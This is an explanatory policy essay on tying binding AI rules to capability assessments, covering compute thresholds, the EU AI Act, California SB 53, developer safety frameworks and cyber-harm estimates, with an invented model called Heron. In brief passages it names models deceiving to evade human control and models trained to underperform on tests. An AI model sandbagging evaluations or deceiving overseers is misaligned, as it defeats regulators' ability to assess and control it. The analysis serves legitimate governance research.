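# Tying binding AI rules to capability assessments, and the delay between assessment and rule

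## What does it mean to tie a binding rule to a capability assessment?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence by making a developer's legal duties depend on what its models can do. Under such a rule, a company has few obligations for a model that can only draft letters and summarise documents, but must test, guard and perhaps withhold one that can break into computer networks. Applying the rule requires a *capability assessment*, which is a structured judgement of a model's abilities, made through tests or by experts. A *binding rule* is a requirement backed by legal consequences such as fines, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company may later drop. The rule's *trigger* is the fact that, once established, makes a legal duty apply.

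Companies tried the idea before legislatures did. The leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a *safety framework*, a written policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) described these policies before regulators had written anything similar into law. Since then, the European Union's AI Act has entered into force, and California and New York have enacted laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Washington think tank CSIS found that the state laws that passed were the modest ones, close to what the industry was already doing (*Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026).

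### From test to duty

In this invented example, a company has built a model called Heron. A law requires developers to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that can carry out a complete attack on a typical small company's network without expert help.

Evaluators start by connecting Heron to forty simulated office networks and telling it to steal a file from each. It succeeds on 22.

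A score of 22 creates no legal duty by itself, so somebody has to judge what it means. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, which makes the result look too strong. But the evaluators had only two weeks, and a patient criminal might get more out of Heron than they did. The evaluators conclude that Heron could rob a small firm from start to finish but would probably fail against a bank.

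The next step is to compare that judgement with the law's *capability threshold*, a level of ability, stated in advance, at which extra duties begin. Heron meets it. If the legislature had written "a well-defended bank" instead of "a typical small company", the rule would not have applied to Heron, even with the same 22 successes and the same judgement.

The duty then applies, so the company must protect Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, sell access only to customers whose identity it has checked, and file a report with the regulator before release. A company that wanted to fight this would probably challenge the evaluators' judgement, since the evidence leaves the most room for argument there.

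The nearest real counterpart is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories test a model, estimate how likely and severe each kind of harm would be, and compare the result with a set of risk tiers. They go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as needed, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

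Unlike the legislature in Heron's case, the EU lets each developer set its own tiers, within limits. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin, in case the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or the model improves after the test. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the timing matters most, because a developer that has fixed its tiers in advance cannot quietly raise its tolerance for risk when a release date is close.

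### Capability, risk and proxy

A *capability* is something a model can do. *Risk*, as Koessler and colleagues use the term, combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. Heron can break into the same number of test networks whether ten thousand criminals have access to it or none do, but the risk is much higher if they have access, and it falls if small firms improve their defences.

Regulators in older industries often set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for Heron. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle a release decision, and they recommend using them to help set capability thresholds instead. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's abilities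 could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass the limit. They also noticed that companies setting thresholds tended to ask whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm without asking how likely this was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

A capability threshold therefore already relies on a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. Existing laws commonly add a second proxy by using training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, to stand in for capability. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a model has the high-level capabilities that bring extra duties once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Such a figure is called a *compute threshold*.

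It rests on an observed pattern, known as scaling laws, that models trained with more computation have generally turned out more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better prediction of text. They write that compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent, but does not reliably predict performance on a single task. A regulator could therefore infer from Heron's training compute that the model is probably strong in general, but could learn very little about whether it can rob a small firm.

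Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and call compute a "very imperfect" one. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission also described training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, but kept it as the most appropriate measure for now.

A rule built on a proxy can be *overinclusive*, covering models that do not pose the risk, or *underinclusive*, missing models that do. Erben and colleagues think a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already overinclusive because it covers earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend 10^26. A compute threshold may also be underinclusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under one: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models,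 expanding a model, and letting a model compute for longer when somebody uses it. The last method adds nothing to the training total, and none of the compute-threshold laws that the paper examined attaches a duty to it.

The case for using compute is mostly practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training, that an outsider can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The paper accepts that capability tracks risk more closely. Like Koessler and colleagues, it proposes using compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to help decide what safeguards those models need. That seems right as long as compute roughly tracks capability. If the two diverge too far, a dangerous model could fall below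 the compute threshold and never be tested.

### Who makes the assessment

Under the EU Code, the developer runs the tests. It has the model before anyone else does, and it has a commercial interest in a mild result. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to call a level of risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate.

Governments have set up their own assessment institutes. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to assess models before public release, according to CSIS. Because the companies take part by agreement, a worrying result does not by itself create a legal duty.

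Developers can also use outside evaluators, and CSIS traces how state legislators have added and removed requirements to do so. New York's legislators required outside evaluation in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed the requirement from the text that the governor signed. California's legislators added a requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois S.B. 315, which the state had approved by mid-2026, requires outside evaluation. How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on access. In most cases, signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give independent evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do so.

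An expert panel weighs evidence that others have gathered. Under *Article 51*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. The Commission may then place that model under the stricter duties even if its training compute is below the threshold.

Each of these assessments covers one model. Experts also write reports on the whole field, some of them periodic, like the International AI Safety Report. These reports describe what the best models can do and where the trend is heading. Such a report cannot trigger a duty for Heron's developer, because it contains no finding about Heron, but it can influence the people who write the rules. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*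 by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which argued neither for nor against any bill. The California Legislature then cited the report in *California SB 53* (2025) as one of its reasons for acting on advances in model capabilities.

### Rules on training and rules on deployment

A rule can impose duties on a developer before or during a model's training, or before its deployment, when the developer sells access, publishes the weights or puts the model to work. Capability is an awkward trigger for a training rule, because an untrained model has no abilities to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says governments turned to compute for this reason, because people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it.

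According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has design ideas, an approximate model size and a limit on available computation three to twelve months before training. In about the last two weeks before training, it has run smaller trial models and committed the hardware, and it can estimate the final FLOP count with high confidence. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Recital 112 justifies this by noting that developers allocate computing resources in advance. Heron's developer could file that notice before training began, but could not include the number of networks Heron would break into. Erben and colleagues admit that a notice at this stage may be of limited use for judging risk.

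Developers get some information earlier. Trends from smaller models give a rough forecast of general performance. Under the Code, developers also estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached, and they run lighter tests at set points during development. They may define these points by elapsed time or compute used. If a half-trained Heron already beats nine of the forty networks, its developer has good reason to tighten security before the run ends.

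A model's capabilities may still not be fully known when training ends. According to *Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, people may understand them better once the model is on the market. A customer might connect Heron to better scanning software and find that it now beats 31 networks, with no further training. A deployment rule can therefore use better, though still incomplete, evidence than a training rule, but it takes effect later. Waiting is a problem when a developer plans to publish the weights, since compliance measures may be harder to carry out after that. A rule that applies only after public release can also miss what the company does with the model in-house, and *Beyond Training* lists the AI Act's exemptions for internal use among the Act's weaknesses.

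### The lag between assessment and rule

The *assessment-to-rule lag* is the time from the measurement of a capability to the day a rule based on that measurement applies. After running their tests, evaluators write up the result and send it to officials or legislators, who must decide that it calls for action. Drafters then turn the finding into legal text and consult the people it will affect. A legislature or agency adopts the text, usually with a *phase-in period* between adoption and the day its duties apply. Developers continue to train and release models throughout this process.

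Heron's case still involves a lag, even though the law was already in force when the evaluators tested the model. The law's drafters chose "a typical small company" as the threshold after reading about earlier, weaker models. They may have been right about those models, but even if the regulator applies the rule to Heron within days, the threshold will rest on old evidence.

Legislators who expect this have to decide how much to fix in the text. If they write a number into a statute, a developer can work out its duties before it spends the money, and a court can check the answer. But the number becomes outdated. By Erben and colleagues' figures, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, while better methods kept reducing the compute a given ability requires. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, and the models just below it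 are more capable every year. California's legislators anticipated this problem in the findings of S.B. 53, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The alternative is to let officials adjust the rule. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to provide ways of changing the number and, if necessary, the metric. This keeps a rule current but gives officials discretion. Developers can no longer be sure how the rule will treat a model by the time it is finished, and officials who can tighten a threshold on good evidence can usually also loosen it under pressure. Erben and colleagues add that companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold in their favour, but they still lean towards continuous assessment by a standing expert body, combined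 with reviews twice a year. They suggest that regulators limit the surprise for developers, whose training runs take two to six months, by publishing the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall.

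## In what ways can a law refer to what a model can do?

The invented law in Heron's case described an ability directly. Few real laws do this. Legislators have mostly preferred facts that are easier to establish, such as the computation used in a training run or a company's revenue. The choice determines who makes the final decision on whether a duty applies, and how early a developer can find out.

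Suppose Heron's developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is above the EU's compute threshold and below the one American states use.

### A compute number

California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. New York and Illinois use the same figure (legal briefing on Mondaq, 2026). Heron's training used 40% fewer operations than that, so none of the three laws covers it, even if it later beats all forty test networks.

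The developer must also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If Heron's developer uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and Heron becomes a frontier model. Without this requirement, a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing one long training process into stages.

The developer, not an official, calculates whether a model qualifies. It can do so early, because California's definition of a "frontier developer" includes a person who has started a training run and intends to use enough compute for the model to qualify. Heron's developer would therefore know its status before it had a model to test, although some duties, such as publishing a summary of the risk assessment, arise only at release.

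The drawback is that the state definitions depend only on the compute threshold and, unlike the EU's, have no second route for models below it. California's legislators narrowed their bill to answer its opponents. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), they excluded foundation models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

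A developer can train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, a technique called *knowledge distillation*, and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition, as quoted by IRMI, is worded almost the same as California's and no longer seems to cover a cheap distilled copy of a frontier model.

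### A capability description with a compute presumption

The EU's AI Act uses capability to decide which general-purpose models belong to a stricter class. Under Article 51, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it "has high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and ...". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard is therefore relative and rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

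Heron is above 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it has such capabilities, but its developer can try to prove otherwise. Suppose rival models already beat 38 of the forty test networks when the developer notifies the Commission. According to the FAQ, the developer may argue that Heron does not match the most advanced models. The legal text is stricter. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, so being somewhat behind the leaders may not be enough.

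The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If it does, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it doesn't, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer that ignored them while waiting for the decision could have been breaking the law the whole time.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold even without an alert from the scientific panel, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of the annex, *Annex XIII*, starts with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that the later criteria include benchmark results and numbers of users. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", so a model with middling capabilities but a very large number of users could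 also qualify. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

Under the text of Article 51, a model can also qualify on capability alone, without designation. If Heron had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP but matched the best models in the world, it would meet the first condition, and its developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. In its FAQ, however, the Commission calls this the "compute threshold condition" and describes the duty to notify only for models that meet the threshold. A developer below the threshold would probably wait to hear from the Commission. But the FAQ summarises guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

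It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model on capability grounds. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 listed the criteria for designation among the work the Commission had de-prioritised. The Brussels Times' report on the Commission's announcement when enforcement began in August 2026, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, mentions the first meeting of the 60-member scientific panel but no designation. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. None of this rules out a designation, but it gives no reason to think that capability findings, rather than FLOP counts,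 have been deciding which models face the stricter duties.

### A general description with a placeholder number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations* quotes both. One was a description. It covered a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

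- making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. If Heron could attack networks but refused to do so, it would still count.

Someone would have had to interpret the order's wording. Heron can rob small firms but would probably fail against a bank, and lawyers could disagree about whether small firms alone are "a wide range" of targets. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for its reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was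 a thousand times lower because a specialised model may become dangerous with far less training than a general one. This is a problem for any law with a single compute threshold.

The reporting duties applied even to companies that had only shown an intent to develop such a model, a stage that suited the placeholder number but not the description of performance.

This design resembles the EU's, but the compute threshold had a different role. Heron's developer could not have rebutted it by showing that the model was weak. A strong model below the threshold would not have had to be reported while the placeholder applied, whatever the description said. However, the Commerce Department had wide discretion over what should replace the placeholder, and could have chosen conditions other than compute. The scheme's weakness was that it rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke without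 a vote in Congress.

### An official test

A government body could also examine a model itself, and its finding could trigger the law's requirements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 comes closest to this in the United States. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency determines which frontier models the order covers, and the order sets no compute figure. But the scheme is voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes certain developers sharing models with the government before public release so that officials can assess them for national security and cybersecurity.

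If officials decided that Heron qualified, its developer could still decline to take part. The order therefore creates a way to identify qualifying models but imposes no duty that depends on the result, though Congress could add one.

An intelligence agency would have some advantages in running such a test. It could use classified knowledge of how attackers work, and it could keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train their models to pass or fail them. It could also replace old tasks without a change in the law. But Heron's developer could not run a secret test in advance, and would learn its legal position only after handing over a finished or nearly finished model. The developer would also struggle to challenge the result in court if it could not see the evidence.

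The EU has official testing with legal force, though for a different purpose. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations when enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Such an evaluation could supply evidence for a designation under Article 51, but the Act does not name a test or score that would decide the designation.

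### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The three state laws use compute to determine which models they cover, then let companies decide which capabilities are dangerous. Under S.B. 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (a *large frontier developer*) must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The statute sets no capability threshold itself, but it defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

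Suppose Heron has had its extra reinforcement learning, so S.B. 53 covers it, and its developer is large enough. The company's framework promises added safeguards for any model that can rob a small firm without expert help. If tests show that Heron can, and the company releases it without the safeguards, the company breaks the law. If it then says it followed the framework, it may break the law again, because S.B. 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class.

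The company might instead change the framework, replacing "a small firm" with "a well-defended bank" so that Heron no longer reaches the threshold. S.B. 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not require anyone to approve the change, and it sets no minimum standard for a threshold. As the law is worded, the company could change the threshold, release Heron and publish the change a few weeks later, although it would have to publish summaries of its risk assessment and the results by the time of release.

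Deleting the cyber threshold would be riskier. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the framework must explain how the company identifies capabilities that could pose such a risk. The statute's text does not settle whether a framework with no cyber threshold meets this requirement. The Attorney General could argue that it does not, and the company could answer that the statute requires it to describe its approach, which is to manage cyber risk by other means.

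From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber had passed, requires the auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied and to describe any material deviations. An auditor could therefore catch the release of Heron without the promised safeguards, but would have much less to report if the company had openly weakened a threshold and published its justification.

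The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, would give outsiders more to judge. It would require licensed organisations to check large frontier developers every six months. They would assess both compliance and whether the company's measures were adequate to address catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The organisations might also have to file a supplemental report if a model showed unexpected capabilities. Under such a law, a company that changed "a small firm" to "a well-defended bank" could get a bad report for that change alone.

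Martino Lena's complaint about the EU also applies here. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It would help an outsider notice that Heron's developer had stopped testing after two weeks, but it would not make the developer continue.

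The thresholds that developers set for themselves are still the closest thing in the state laws to a capability trigger. The developer compares test results with a stated level of ability, usually before release, and legal consequences follow. These thresholds can be far more specific than anything a legislature would write, but they have legal force only as long as the company keeps them.

### Unfamiliarity

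Governments single out frontier models partly because nobody yet knows everything these models can do. *Legal Considerations* discusses applying stricter duties to models that regulators do not yet understand.

The precedent is chemical regulation. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, as the paper describes it, a company needs a licence to manufacture any "new chemical substance", meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the country. The requirement can therefore cover a substance that turns out to be harmless but not a highly poisonous one that is already listed, which other rules can deal with.

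None of the AI laws and orders described here works this way. If one did, Heron might come under strict duties as the first model able to carry out an entire attack on a company. Once regulators had studied what it could do and how criminals might use it, Heron would leave the category, and ordinary rules for known risks could apply instead. The category would keep up with the frontier without anyone amending a numerical threshold.

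Deciding what counts as new is difficult. A model's identity is less stable than that of a chemical substance, which can be identified by its structure and behaves the same way from year to year. After another month of training, Heron might be the same product with fewer errors, or it might have abilities that nobody has examined. *Legal Considerations* concludes that a law would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator that can classify models through a set procedure. The proxy might be available before training, but the regulator would usually have to wait for a model to examine.

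Training compute has already served as such a proxy. When the Biden administration and California's legislators first chose a threshold of 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, according to the paper. No one would have known what a model above the threshold could do. That justification weakens as more models pass it. Mondaq's briefing puts the current total at "only a handful", but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

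### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing a law's coverage on the developer instead of the model. A law might apply, for example, to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. They expect five to ten firms in the United States to be at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

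They argue that a model-based trigger misses abilities that come from outside the model. Powerful AI products now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power available when they run. If Heron's developer links it to a vulnerability scanner and a second model that plans attacks, the combination may be far more dangerous than Heron alone, but Heron's training compute stays the same. A law that covers the company applies to the whole combination.

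They also think a definition based on the properties of models will quickly become outdated, and that a regulator with the power to update it would struggle to do so. Critics of California's vetoed S.B. 1047 similarly argued that falling compute costs would bring many ordinary models above its threshold. A spending trigger would be less exposed to this problem if staying at the frontier continues to cost far more than ordinary AI development.

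Finally, some risks do not come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's internal safety systems, or steal a training method that a rival could use. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to examine such activities along with the models. They note that American regulators have long supervised financial and insurance companies in this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly. They would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role.

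The proposal is weakest against a small company with a strong model. Ten researchers might distil a frontier model, or fine-tune one whose weights are public, and produce something as dangerous as Heron while spending too little to set off any spending trigger. The proposal depends on the most serious risks appearing first at the largest developers. That is plausible for abilities that only the newest models have, but it doesn't cover what happens once those abilities become cheap to reproduce.

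The law's measure of size also matters. The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The legislature later replaced this with a definition based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also uses revenue, and its legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill.

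Revenue is easy to check, but it measures what a company sells rather than what it builds. Suppose that Heron's developer had raised $3 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and sold nothing. It would be a large developer under a spending rule. Under S.B. 53, it would become a frontier developer once Heron passed 10^26 operations, but it would escape the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. The Great American AI Act draft would not even count it as a frontier developer, because that category requires more than $50 million in revenue. A company that already has large sales could not avoid S.B. 53's revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries, because the law adds together the revenues of affiliated companies.

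The state laws combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which models count and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. This works tolerably well when the duty is to test, disclose or keep a framework, because a company covered unnecessarily faces little more than extra paperwork. But a company's size would be a poor reason to withhold a particular model. A company with $40 billion in revenue may release a letter-writing assistant and Heron in the same week, and a regulator can learn which of them needs the safeguards only from an assessment of the models.

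### How the triggers compare

S.B. 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the statute's definitions, to consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, how complex it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and company size do well by these criteria, which helps explain why legislators have relied on them. The criteria do not include how closely a definition tracks dangerous abilities.

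| Trigger | Ease of measurement | Resistance to ageing | Scope for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute number (California, New York, Illinois) | High: the developer can estimate it before training | Low: better methods produce more ability from the same compute | Considerable: distillation, or more computation when the model runs |
| Capability description with a compute presumption (Article 51) | High for the number, low for the description | Medium: the description follows the best models, but the number stays fixed until the Commission changes it | Smaller: the Commission can designate a model below the number, if it learns of the model's abilities |
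| General description with a placeholder number (Executive Order 14110) | High for the placeholder, low for the description | Depends on how promptly the agency replaces the placeholder | Same as for a compute number while the placeholder applies |
| Official test (June 2026 order, voluntary) | Low for the developer, which cannot test itself in advance; officials need access to the model | High if officials keep renewing the test | Complete while the scheme is voluntary; under a binding scheme, a developer could withhold the strongest version |
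| Developer's own thresholds (S.B. 53 and similar laws) | Varies with how precisely the developer writes them | High in principle, since the developer can revise them at any time | Large: the developer can also loosen them |
| Unfamiliarity (no AI law yet) | Low: nobody has an agreed measure of how new a model is | High: models leave the category as regulators come to understand them | A developer could present a new model as an update to a known one |
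| Company size (revenue tiers in state laws; spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal) | High: the figures are in the company's accounts | Fairly high while frontier development remains expensive | Small for established companies; strong models from small developers escape |

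## Are capability assessments good enough to carry a legal duty?

An assessment that supports a legal duty has to measure the right thing, produce the same result for different testers, have a justifiable cut-off and resist gaming. If Heron's developer released the model without the safeguards and appealed the resulting fine, its lawyers would ask how well forty simulated networks represent those of real firms, whether a second team of evaluators would also have counted 22 successes, and why 22 was enough to require safeguards. The regulator would want to know whether the company had trained the model to do badly on the test.

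An existing test of cyberattack capability could probably support a duty to add safeguards, but no test for biological weapons can do so yet. In both fields, success on a test is much better evidence about a model's abilities than failure is, because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with them.

### Why the companies' thresholds cannot be compared

A legislature looking for a threshold would naturally start with the ones companies already use. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common minimum.

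The three companies' policies on cyberattacks had little in common. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold only if it helps with serious attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It put off the decision in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026, although it continued to test for cyber abilities.

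The difference mattered in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, but this activated no protocol under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for it to cross.

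Outsiders often can't check the existing thresholds because the companies rely on internal tests. Their wording is also a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It added that many models already give the "significant help" described in the upper threshold if the wording is taken literally, and that it would probably revise that wording. S.B. 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a court might one day have to decide whether to read such wording literally even though the company itself does not.

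### Turning a test score into harm

Anterola and colleagues try to make the thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. They divide cybercrime into ten *pathways*, such as phishing or ransomware. For each pathway they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). They do this with and without the AI model, and add up the differences:

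added harm = sum over pathways of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, where customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers. It is 2 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, the factor is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals and 0.09 for the most sophisticated attackers, such as states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

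The paper estimates how much ransomware damage to large companies would increase if a developer offered the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It assumes that without AI, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. The model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000. The paper assumes 60% of these succeed, since Mythos Preview completed six of ten attacks on the simulated network. The 3,000 extra successes would do $12 billion of damage a year.

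| How the developer releases the model | Factor for this pathway | Added harm per year, this pathway | Added harm per year, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
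| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Almost every input here is an assumption, as the paper openly states. Its authors chose the 50,000 attempts, the 50% success rate and the $4 million so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year. That estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 10% rise in attempts and the release factors are their own guesses. The 60% comes from a measurement, but applying it to real companies is another assumption.

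Other reasonable choices give very different answers. The paper also estimates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60% and lowers the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. But the $12 billion covers only the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the same formula would give $32 billion.

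The paper compares its totals with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in S.B. 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is inexact because the statute refers to a single incident, while the paper adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Still, the estimated damage from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs the world only $100 billion a year. The estimate would also stay above $1 billion if better defences cancelled out all the extra low-skilled crime, which makes up about 73% of the total.

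The $1 billion would also work poorly as a legal cut-off because, by the paper's own figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year, mainly through phishing and similar crimes. Nearly every capable model would exceed the cut-off, so the formula would do little to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Going from six completed attacks to none lowers the total by about a quarter, while going from public access to vetted customers lowers it by a factor of about 200. If the release factors are even roughly right, a rule about who may use a model would lower the total far more than a rule about its test score.

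But a regulator would have to check whether they are right. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. Proving that would take data on how often false identities pass the customer checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how easily thieves could take over an account or steal the weights. Much of this data may not be public.

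### A provisional floor for cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum on whether a model can complete the full 32-step attack, not on the dollar figures. A model would need enhanced safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. Testers would specify the software around the model in advance and limit the model to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Higher levels of the scale would cover finding vulnerabilities without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

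The argument for a cut-off of zero is that nobody has to defend a particular number, as they would with 5%. Zero also marks a real change, because no tested model from before 2026 completed the attack even once. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the first to do so.

This test is probably the best candidate for a legal trigger so far. It covers an attack from start to finish, and an outside laboratory could run it. But it doesn't measure success against real victims. Every model also starts from the same point of entry, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model would find its own way in. The paper also lists independent replication as still to be done.

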